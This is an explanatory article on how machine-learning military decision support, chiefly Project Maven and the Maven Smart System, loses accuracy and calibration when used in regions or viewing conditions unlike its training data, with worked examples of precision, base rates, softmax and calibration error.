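# Military decision support in regions missing from the training data

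## How a recommendation depends on where the data came from

Military decision support software gives a commander or an analyst findings, forecasts or recommendations, but a person makes the decision. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in satellite pictures, sift intercepted messages, estimate where an attack is likely, match weapons to targets and compare plans. Many of the newer systems rely on machine learning, so their behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by an engineer. Those examples, called training data, come from particular places, languages and years, but a force may use the system somewhere else.

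Decision support is older than machine learning and is not limited to war. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel counts navigation software and shopping recommendations as decision support because they collect information or propose an option and leave the choice to the user. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang list the stages of military targeting as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving a target, and note that software can assist at any of them. They are wary of the word "support" because a system can also diminish the human role it should assist.

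### From sensor to approval

Suppose a drone films a truck on a country road. The US military's main targeting and planning platform is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. The steps in Maven that could lead from the footage to a recommendation are public in outline. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes them.

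The platform first gathers sensor data. In 2024, the installation at US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. A computer-vision model, which locates and sorts objects in images, then draws a yellow box around the truck and labels it. An analyst keeps or rejects the label. A map then shows the truck alongside other detections, friendly forces and whatever the databases hold about the area and its civilians.

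If a user selects the truck as a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can also search thousands of earlier detections for patterns and help draft courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff compares before the commander chooses. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects through the same sensors.

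Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* (2026). How much they can examine before deciding is a separate question. Tamara Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (2026), written for the defence publisher Janes, reports that Palantir's software can automate parts of the targeting process so that an operator approves a target and the system links the sensor to the weapon. Fewer people also handle the intermediate steps. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the US 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000.

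Holland Michel describes linked systems in which one identifies a threat, a second plans the response and a third picks the weapon. A mistake by the first becomes an input to the others, which he calls a cascading error. If the first system misidentifies the threat, the recommendation will be bad even if the ranking of aircraft is flawless.

### Learning from labelled examples

Some decision aids still work well when moved to a new region. A program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed uses the same formula over any country. Similarly, a rule-based missile warning system checks each object against a few criteria that engineers chose, such as size, altitude, speed and trajectory.

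A learned detector is trained on images that people have collected and labelled, for example as truck, bus or empty road. A training program repeatedly runs the model on these images, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the difference. The trained model then gives a new image a score for each label, which reflects how closely the object matches the labelled examples. Holland Michel describes each of the millions of parameters as, in effect, an assumption about what some observed characteristic means, and says the system has in a sense scripted these assumptions itself.

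The model can learn any feature that separates trucks from everything else in the training examples, even one that a person wouldn't consider essential to a truck. If the labelled military trucks all stood on pale, dry ground, the model may treat pale ground as evidence of a truck and give a lower score to a truck on a muddy road. An ordinary detector still computes scores for the labels it has when a scene is unfamiliar, and its stated confidence may stay high while its accuracy drops. Engineers call this a calibration failure.

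This problem is generally called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Holland Michel notes that even subtle changes in how someone collects the data can cause errors, so a new camera over a familiar valley might be enough. Changes in people's behavior can also cause distribution shift, even in the same region. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a paper from Georgetown and New York universities, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note that models which had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

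The complaint that "the system has no data on this region" is imprecise because it can cover quite different faults. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticizes domain adaptation methods, which adjust a model from one kind of data to another with few or no new labels, for treating the shift as a single thing and not separating its causes. For military use, at least four causes need to be separated. The place may look different. Real targets may be rarer or more common there. The same signs may mean something else to the people who live there. Finally, apart from any problem with training, the system's records of the place may be missing or out of date.

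### When the place looks different

Probasco and colleagues use floods to illustrate how the same thing can look different from region to region. Research from 2019 had used overhead imagery to identify flooded buildings, and they compare pictures from Houston, Germany and Russia. All three show a building surrounded by water, but the landscapes are very different, so a model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily perform well on the others. They do not measure how much performance would drop. They add that operators can sometimes, but not always, see the performance degrade.

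Measurements do exist for civilian tasks. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, took pairs of regions, a source and a target, and trained one model on each. They then tested both models in the target region and computed the relative loss:

Δ = (accuracy of the source model − accuracy of the target model) ÷ accuracy of the target model × 100%

In a hypothetical case where a locally trained model gets 80 percent of the target's images right and an imported one gets 60 percent, Δ is −25 percent. Physical distance was a poor predictor of Δ before labels were collected in the target region, and image similarity was a better one. For tagged photographs from 62 countries, the rank correlation with the loss had a magnitude of about 0.42 for physical distance and about 0.71 for a measure based on image similarity, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The similarity measure uses optimal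 transport, which matches one collection of images to another so that the total difference between matched images is as small as possible, and takes that total as the distance between the collections.

A neighbouring country can therefore be harder for a model than a remote one that resembles the training region. Resemblance predicts difficulty only roughly, however. The best correlation was about 0.65 for satellite images of buildings and land use in 25 countries, and only about 0.34 for a set of photographs of common objects. A planner could use such a measure to decide where to test first, but it is hardly precise enough to justify skipping tests anywhere.

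Crop mapping shows a broadly similar pattern. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a model on three continents after it had learned its crop categories from United States data. Average overall accuracy fell as the regions became less like the American data. But scores that give every crop equal weight ranked the regions differently, so which region did worst depends partly on the scoring. Results also varied widely within each region's reference maps.

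Software can warn users when incoming imagery differs from the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared tools that judge a whole window of data with tools that judge each sample separately. The window methods generally detected shifts better but took longer, which is awkward for a force that wants to act within minutes. If a tool detects no shift, that shows only that the imagery resembles the training data.

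### When real targets are rarer

The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system examines in an area. It can make a system useless even when every truck looks exactly as it did in training.

A hypothetical detector finds 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. It examines 1,000 trucks in each of two areas. In the first area 200 are military, and in the second only 10 are. The person reading the alerts most needs to know the detector's precision, the share of alerts that are correct.

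| | 200 military, 800 civilian | 10 military, 990 civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 16 | about 20 |
| Precision | about 92% | about 31% |
| Share of all vehicles sorted correctly | 96.4% | 97.9% |

With the same detector, about one alert in twelve is wrong in the first area, and more than two in three are wrong in the second. Overall accuracy is still slightly higher in the second area, because nearly all the vehicles there are civilian and the detector rarely flags civilian vehicles. An evaluation that reported only overall accuracy would therefore show the detector performing better in the second area.

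In general, with detection rate r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With a detection rate r of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.02, precision drops below one half when fewer than about 22 in 1,000 vehicles are military. To restore 92 percent precision in the second area without losing any detections, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.08 percent. Operators can instead require a higher score before the system issues an alert, but the system will then usually miss more military vehicles.

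An analyst who has worked for months in the first area has learned, correctly, that the alerts there are nearly always right. If the analyst trusts alerts just as much in the second area, where the screen may look the same, that trust becomes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence.

### When the same signs mean something else

A system can also identify an object correctly but be wrong about what it implies. Holland Michel gives the example of a person with a weapon. The system may correctly report the weapon with high confidence, but hunters and police officers carry weapons too, and even in an area of active hostilities, a weapon alone does not make its carrier a lawful target. A rule that treats armed people as targets may have worked tolerably well elsewhere, but it will pick out the wrong people where many civilians carry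 weapons.

The same goes for behaviour. Some systems detect anomalies by establishing what is normal and flagging whatever departs from it, but normal driving, hours and gatherings vary from place to place. A system might rate a vehicle as hostile because it drives unusually, comes from a particular district and appears soon after a nearby attack. Each of those signs rests on an assumption about how people in that place behave. Language raises a similar problem. Probasco and colleagues warn against assessing social movements across the Middle East with a tool that estimates public mood but that its makers optimised for one dialect of Arabic.

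Holland Michel recounts the best-known case, in which SKYNET, a US data analytics system, gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to Al Qaeda based on his location and phone use. The probability was higher than it gave many actual members. A war correspondent visits the places that fighters visit and talks to the people they talk to. The case shows that journalists and fighters can produce similar location and phone data for different reasons, but it does not establish that data from the wrong region caused the error.

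People also misjudge such things without computers. In December 2008 decision makers approved an air strike on civilians carrying oxygen tanks in Gaza after mistaking the tanks for rockets. A sharper picture might have corrected that mistake about an object, but it would not have helped the journalist. The data about him were presumably accurate, but the system had no information about why he was there.

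### When the records are missing or stale

A truck detector learns what trucks look like, but not that the building beside the road became a clinic last year. The system depends on maps, lists of protected sites and intelligence databases for that information. People compile these sources, and the software consults them during use. If a record is missing or stale (once true but not updated), the fault lies in these sources, not in the training data.

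Gaps in training data and outdated records need different fixes. Retraining the detector on thousands of local images will not add the missing clinic to the map, and correcting the map will not stop the detector from mistaking local buses for troop carriers. A region can have either problem without the other, though places that receive little attention probably have both.

Even when records exist, they may be out of date or missing from the system that needs them. In October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Operators had not loaded a list of non-military facilities into the aircraft's guidance system, and Holland Michel reports that this contributed to their mistaking the hospital for a Taliban compound. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a similar problem in Iran in 2026. According to a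 preliminary US assessment, intelligence maps did not show that part of a former military base had long since become a school. A model that recognized images perfectly would still have repeated either mistake, because it would have relied on the same records.

### Why coverage is uneven

Much military footage comes from the sites of past operations. According to CSIS, drone surveillance was ubiquitous during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the cameras produced more video than the trained analysts could watch. A force will therefore have many overhead pictures of vehicles from the places where it has fought, but may have very few from the place where it fights next. Coverage can also be uneven within one theatre, since a single sensor may send a large volume of data from one area while units elsewhere report badly or not at all.

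Someone has to label footage before it can be used as training data. Some of the drone video from those wars was never even reviewed. In 2022, an executive of the satellite imaging company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's fleet. Labeling them would take additional time. Scarce labels also push civilian scientists to use models outside the regions they were trained in. Zhang and colleagues describe the common practice of training models in data-rich regions, often Western countries, and then using them in data-poor ones, often in the Global South.

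Test data are also scarce. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors* finds that DOTAv2, a standard collection of aerial images for comparing detectors, is concentrated in certain places and periods. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a paper on detecting shadows in aerial images, found no earlier overhead dataset that had human-checked labels, covered several cities and defined a test of how well a model trained in one city works in another. Without a test set from a region, a developer may not know that the model fails there.

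More data from the same places is a weak substitute for data from varied places. *FOTBCD* (2026), a study of software that detects changes to buildings, drew its training images from 25 French departments with different climates, terrain and architecture. Models trained on geographically narrower datasets performed poorly on these images, while models trained on the French set performed more evenly across datasets. The finding supports collecting data widely, but the images all come from France, so an army could not use it to predict how a French-trained model would perform in the Sahel.

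The limits are different for text. Language models learn from websites, books and other published writing, so a language in which people publish little supplies few examples, even if many people speak it. A dialect that people rarely write supplies even fewer.

Adversaries also limit the available data by concealing their most valuable equipment, which is often rare to begin with. Some are better than others at avoiding collection or planting false signs. They also change their tactics once they know what an opponent is looking for, so data that were representative in spring may be obsolete by autumn. Data on political events are scarce because few such events have been recorded. Probasco and colleagues put the number of recorded uprisings at hundreds at most, compared with vastly more weather observations. Simulated examples can fill some gaps where the mechanics are well understood, as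 with tanks, missiles and ships, because engineers can check the simulation against the real thing. There is rarely anything to check a simulation against when it predicts how a town will react to a raid.

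## Project Maven's move from the Middle East to Africa

The Pentagon's first image-recognition models to reach an active conflict were trained mostly on Middle Eastern footage, and the team that built them then took them to Somalia. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work had set up Project Maven in April 2017 to automatically find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran the project day to day under Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, and the team fielded its first models that December.

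Project Maven started cautiously, with drone video. According to Allen (2017), AI experts had advised the Pentagon to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Analysts were already spending much of their time counting cars and people on screens and typing the totals into spreadsheets. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Allen explains that a model needs that many to work across different altitudes, view angles, image resolutions, and sparse or crowded scenes.

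The team trained its models on thousands of hours of archived battlefield video from the Middle East, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, told The Wire China that the team could not use several years of old footage because it was incompatible with current systems. The team had to persuade military units to supply new video.

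### The first deployment

Early reports disagree about where the models were sent. Government Executive placed the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. But in May 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, said at a conference in Washington that the first deployment had been to US Africa Command. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* dates the software's use there from December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the site was Baledogle, in Somalia.

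The location was much more likely Africa. In December, Shanahan spoke of refining the algorithm six times in about eight days. Defense Daily quotes Floyd as saying of the first deployment to Africa, "I think we trained that algorithm six times in five days." The two officers were presumably describing the same episode.

In Manson's account, the team chose Somalia because a failure there would upset fewer people and because a member knew a commander in the country, not for any resemblance to the training footage.

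Shanahan described the new surroundings as "just different enough" from the old ones. They had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that the team had not seen in some of the training videos. Scrub adds many small upright shapes that could look like people from above. A detector with labels only for people, vehicles and buildings has to give a goat one of those labels or leave it unmarked.

Floyd gave the example of a palm tree that the software labelled as a person. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, adds that the early algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, the software marked trees as people and rocks as buildings. American drones had filmed Afghanistan for years, so the errors cannot be due only to unfamiliar ground; the first models were also not very good.

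The team had linked the detector to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that works out an object's coordinates and displays it on a map. Analysts had previously done this by hand. If the detector mislabelled a palm tree as a person in the video, the error could now appear on the map too.

Users disliked the software. It assessed each video frame separately, so the box around an object flickered as the model found it in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it.

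The project then sent someone who understood the work of watching drone video to work alongside the analysts. He persuaded them to try the software again and helped adjust how its detections appeared. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinion began to shift during a live raid, when the software marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the screeners had seen.

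### Three early accuracy figures

Government Executive reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80 percent just over a week in, after several updates. Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, by security scholar Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, puts the accuracy of early detections lower, at around 50 percent. It also reports many false detections and difficulty in telling men, women and children apart. Kraus writes that more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong, even after operators had begun to find some use for them.

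These figures may come from different sites and weeks, but they could also describe the same software. Suppose 100 people and vehicles appear in an hour of video. The software draws 160 boxes, of which 80 are correct and 80 surround bushes, rocks and shadows. It has found 80 percent of the real objects, but its precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is only 50 percent. Government Executive does not define "correctly", so its 80 percent could be either the share of real objects found or the precision, a difference that matters to an analyst who has to check every box.

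### How the retraining loop works

By May 2018 the team had a procedure for correcting a model while it was in use. C4ISRNet gives the steps as Floyd described them:

1. An analyst sees a wrong label, such as a palm tree marked as a person, and presses a button that reads "train AI".
2. The software captures the video frames on either side of that moment.
3. The team sends the frames out of the theatre of operations to labellers, who correct them.
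4. The developer retrains and optimises the model with the corrected images.
5. The team sends the new version back to the field.

The neighbouring frames are useful because a drone moves as it films. A few seconds of video may show the same palm from several angles, so one press of the button can produce many corrected images.

Floyd said the team had expected all this to take a long time but could do it in about a day or less. Six retrainings in five days is one every 20 hours, and Shanahan's figure of six in eight days is one every 32 hours.

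The procedure depends first on someone watching the screen and thinking a correction is worth the effort. While the operators in Somalia had the software disconnected, they had no detections to correct.

It also depends on a way to move data. Shultz and Clarke describe how engineers bought multi-terabyte hard drives and mailed them to units in the field. The units filled the drives with their richest data and sent them to the command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. Staff there copied the data to one platform, selected what was useful and copied it to another platform for labelling. They then moved it back to portable drives for the laboratory that developed the algorithms. Fifty or more drives were in circulation at any time.

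That is hard to reconcile with a one-day turnaround, unless the short clips from the button were sent separately from these bulk collections. But Shultz and Clarke also call early attempts to retrain at remote bases "fraught with shortcomings". Clarke's command was a willing partner in the project, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

Labellers were another weak point. Floyd praised the airmen who labelled images for three or four months while they waited for security clearances. But Manson told The Wire China that using volunteers from the armed services did not work because they were neither good enough nor consistent. Some were so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The project then tried commercial firms, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. A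 model retrained on bad labels will learn the labeller's mistakes along with the corrections.

### What the loop cannot catch

The feedback loop works best for false alarms, since anyone watching can see a box around a palm tree. When the model misses an object, no box appears, so an analyst can report the miss only by spotting the object unaided. But the Pentagon had started Maven because its analysts could not watch all the video.

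Suppose 100 people appear in a day's footage. The model marks 60, and analysts notice 25 of the other 40. They can send those 25 misses for retraining, but nobody knows about the remaining 15. If the team scored the model against only the 85 known people, it would calculate a detection rate of about 71 percent, when the true rate is 60 percent.

The unseen 15 are probably the hardest cases, such as people under thick scrub. Retraining would therefore tend to improve the model most on objects that analysts can already find. To learn about the rest, a team would have to label a sample of footage frame by frame, including stretches where neither the software nor the analysts on duty had reported anything.

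Some errors go uncorrected because the analyst makes the same mistake as the software. If the software labels a shovel as a rifle and the analyst agrees, nobody reports the error. Analysts who trust its labels too readily will also report fewer errors, and the drop may look like an improvement in the model.

### The confidence slider

Floyd also described a "slide rule" for confidence. The model gives each detection a score, and the operator sets the lowest score that will appear on the screen. An operator might set it at 80 percent, or lower it to 20 percent to see extra detections that could include things a person would not normally see. Floyd said algorithms in the field had already picked up objects "the human eye missed" a couple of times.

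Suppose the software scores 100 detections above 80 percent, and 90 of them are correct. It scores another 300 between 20 and 80 percent, and 120 of those are correct. With the slider at 80, the operator sees 90 real objects and 10 false alarms. At 20, the operator sees 210 real objects and 190 false alarms. A team guarding a patrol against ambush might accept the lower setting, because missing one gunman could be fatal. An analyst who has to put names and coordinates on a target list would have reason to prefer the higher one.

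The slider changes which detections appear on the screen but does not change the model or its scores. About eight in ten detections scored at 80 percent will be correct only if the model's calibration holds in the new region. If palm trees in Somalia score as high as people, no slider setting will separate them. The operator has to find this out by checking detections against what is there.

The setting also affects what the model can learn from retraining. At 80 percent, operators never see the lower-scoring detections, so they cannot confirm or correct them. A low setting reveals more of the model's errors, but reviewing the extra detections takes up the analyst time that Maven was supposed to free.

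### A separate model for each region

Floyd said that an algorithm tailored to one part of the world would not be perfect for another, and that the project would have separate algorithms for different geographic regions. Operators would choose the one that suited their mission.

Training a model on local examples makes sense for a force that stays in one place long enough to collect them. It is harder for a force that has to move quickly, because someone must gather and label the imagery before the model can be trained. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images. Choosing among the finished algorithms also takes work. In 2021 and 2022, the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

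Regions are also a rough way to divide the world. The same Ukrainian field is white in February and green in June, and a model trained on one season may do badly in the other. Image similarity was a better guide than distance in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so it may make more sense to sort models by terrain and season, and perhaps by the enemy's equipment, than by military command.

### Does fast retraining solve the problem?

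Floyd compared a newly deployed algorithm to a young airman on the first day of work, who needs a little while to understand the mission and the area. He argued for giving troops "an 80 percent capability" with a good user guide and the means to improve it, knowing that retraining would start on day one. Cukor went further. He believed that putting AI on the battlefield before it was ready was the only way to improve it and build fighters' trust in it, Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*.

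This approach has much in its favor. The team could not have collected Somali footage from an office in Washington, and analysts at the site knew which mistakes mattered. The reported rise from 60 to 80 percent came in days. But the comparison with a new airman is too generous, because an airman who cannot make out a shape can ask a colleague, while the detector either labels it or leaves it unlabeled.

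The gain also did not last when the models moved again, this time to the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent there, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure for accuracy, 30 percent or lower, and added that the objects were different as well as the background. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the landscape.

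Ukraine was a harder test, because in 2022 the models were supposed to help in a large war that had already begun. They failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they could not assess battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The Americans used more satellites, collected pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the models, after which the scores began to recover.

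In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes officials asking Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and retraining them overnight. She told The Wire China that the recovery nevertheless took time. Both can be true, since one training run may finish overnight while collecting and labelling new imagery takes much longer. Kraus writes that by May, about three months after the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. On its busiest day it passed 267. Some of the delay came from other technical difficulties, so the three months are not a measure of retraining time.

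Retraining clearly helped in Ukraine, but conditions were unusually favourable. A long column of tanks on a known road gave the labellers many examples of what the models had to find. They would have far fewer against an enemy that hides its vehicles. Even with the improved models, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after the deployment.

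The military has since tried to collect data before it needs them. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models on them, and officials later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. One cause is that some of the boats that carry the software have only one camera, and a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking.

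Fast retraining thus fixes part of the problem, one place at a time, after the errors have started. Allen called the stakes relatively low when the software was counting cars, but Maven has since become a targeting system, where errors in the first few days can kill people. A commander who plans to rely on it in the opening days of a war needs to know how it will perform before the first retraining.

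### The 2024 figures and what has replaced them

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In Military Times's summary of the data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, that the training data emphasised deserts, and that Maven was less successful in other environments.

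Maven may have improved between December 2017 and 2024, even though its accuracy was 60 percent both times. The early trial covered people, cars and buildings in video from small drones. By 2024 Maven was also searching satellite imagery for military equipment, which is probably harder. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of test conditions. If a quarter of the images came from poor conditions, a model that got 30 percent of those right and 70 percent of the rest would average 60 percent.

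Manson says the project long struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance. Its staff also argued that comparing the algorithms with people was unfair, since software can search far more territory than any analyst and pass what it finds to a person for checking. Maven could also be faster. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second.

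By late 2026 these figures were out of date, and the public record contained no newer overall rate. CSIS wrote in 2026 that, by all accounts, the Maven Smart System had improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gave no detection rate. Military Times, reporting on the war with Iran that year, still relied on the 2024 data.

Much more information is public about the system's growth. Floyd spoke of five or six locations in May 2018, and Kraus reports more than 60 sites over that year. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a five-year contract that would extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. Every combatant command now uses it, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

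The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 by 22 September 2026 and quotes a Pentagon official linking the latest increase to the war with Iran. That month, the Pentagon's AI chief said the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier ones, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

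In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, notes that some 5,500 Marines had used the system in one month that summer, and that the Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application. Marines who log in to file a report count as users, so the total does not show how many people check the software's detections or send back corrections.

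## The Air Force target recogniser that was confident and wrong

Maven's confidence slider is useful only if a score of 80 percent means roughly the same in a new place as in the old one. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recogniser whose confidence scores were far from its actual accuracy.

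The Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and the program performed well. It then gave the program data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly straight above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson put the accuracy on the second set at "maybe about 25 percent". He was more worried by the program's stated confidence, which was about 90 percent. He blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data, but didn't see the result as a reason to give up on automatic target detection.

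Almost everything else about the test is unknown. The Air Force has not named the program or published the number of images, the labels the recogniser could choose from or the scoring method. With several missiles in view, a recogniser can miss one, mislabel one or report one that isn't there, and Simpson did not say which of these counted as errors in calculating the 25 percent figure. His statement that "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" most naturally describes an average confidence score of 90 percent, but it could also mean that 90 percent of the answers had high confidence scores.

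The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell how much each contributed to the failure. Simpson did not mention a change of region. The case still matters for a force that moves to a new region, because viewing conditions often change too. Strong air defences may keep aircraft at a distance, where their sensors view vehicles from the side, and satellites may have to replace drones.

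Later versions of the story changed these details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* described the missile as surface-to-air and the score as a "90% confidence interval", which is a range of values, not a score. A 2026 article in Air Force Times gave the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test, and Defense One did not say that it took place in the field.

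### A public experiment with viewing angle

The nearest published equivalent is a radar study, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* Shaya (2026) trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images and varied the depression angle, which measures how steeply the radar looks down. Networks trained at one angle got 83 to 89 percent right on held-out images from that angle. Average accuracy was about 58 percent when the training and test angles differed by 15 degrees, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Random guessing would score 2.5 percent. The 26 percent is close to Simpson's figure by coincidence, since the vehicles, labels and probably the sensors differed, but the experiment shows that a change of angle alone can cause a fall of that size.

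Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. Results depended on the distance to the nearest training angle. Shaya did not test whether extra angles help when the number of images also increases.

A force is more likely to have a partial library, with most vehicles recorded at the new angle and a few missing. In the hardest version of this that Shaya simulated, the network was trained on images of all 40 vehicles at 15 degrees and 30 of them at 60 degrees, then tested on all 40 at 60 degrees. It correctly identified 9 percent of the images of the ten missing types. When the training data had no images at 60 degrees for any vehicle, the figure was 22 percent, so adding images of most vehicles made the network worse at recognising the rest. It labelled nearly 90 percent of the images of missing vehicles as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at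 that angle. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to treat the look of an image taken at a steep angle as evidence for those 30.

It still named 69 percent of the 30 familiar types correctly. An analyst who checked it on those types would find that it worked tolerably well. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident identifications but did not measure the confidence scores, so this part of the comparison with the Air Force test is an inference.

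### Why a score can stay high

A typical classifier computes a raw score for each label it knows and turns the raw scores into percentages with a function called softmax:

confidence in label i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)]

A classifier with three labels, missile launcher, fuel truck and bus, might give an image raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives confidences of about 94, 5 and 2 percent. Apart from rounding, the confidences add up to 100 percent whatever is in the picture. If the object is a mobile crane, the launcher label still gets 94 percent, because the formula compares the launcher only with the fuel truck and the bus.

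The percentages depend only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 94 percent, even though the object may resemble none of the three. An unfamiliar sensor can also raise the confidence. If its harsher images double the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0, the launcher's share rises to 99.7 percent without any new evidence that the object is a launcher.

Some detectors have an extra label for background or score each label separately, so the percentages need not add up to 100. These detectors can reject an object, but they also learned what to reject from the training images, so a crane that appears in none of those images may still score as a launcher. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) deals with unknown objects that closely resemble a known class.

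A model's internal features may also hide the change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to images and tested 16 encoders, programs that turn an image into a list of numbers from which a simpler classifier picks the label. Encoders trained on satellite or aerial pictures produced numbers that changed less than those from encoders trained on ordinary photographs, but they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. With the satellite and aerial encoders, about 14 percent of images were badly displaced and confidently given the wrong label, compared with 6 percent for the others.

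A plausible explanation is that the classifier never receives the signal that would lower its confidence. But the evidence is only a correlation, and Panopticon, a satellite-trained encoder, fits it poorly. Its numbers changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

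ECE = Σ (number of answers in bin ÷ total answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a recogniser gives 100 answers, all at 90 percent confidence, and 25 are correct, there is one occupied bin and the error is |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, or 65 points. If it instead gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence, with 30 correct, and 40 answers at 60 percent, with 24 correct, the first group has a gap of 40 points and the second has none. The first group makes up 0.6 of the answers, so the overall error is 0.6 × 40, or 24 points.

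The Air Force did not publish the individual scores, so nobody can calculate the recogniser's exact calibration error. But if Simpson's two figures are averages over the same answers, the error was at least 65 points. Gaps in different bins can't cancel out in this measure, so splitting the scores into more bins could only raise the total or leave it the same.

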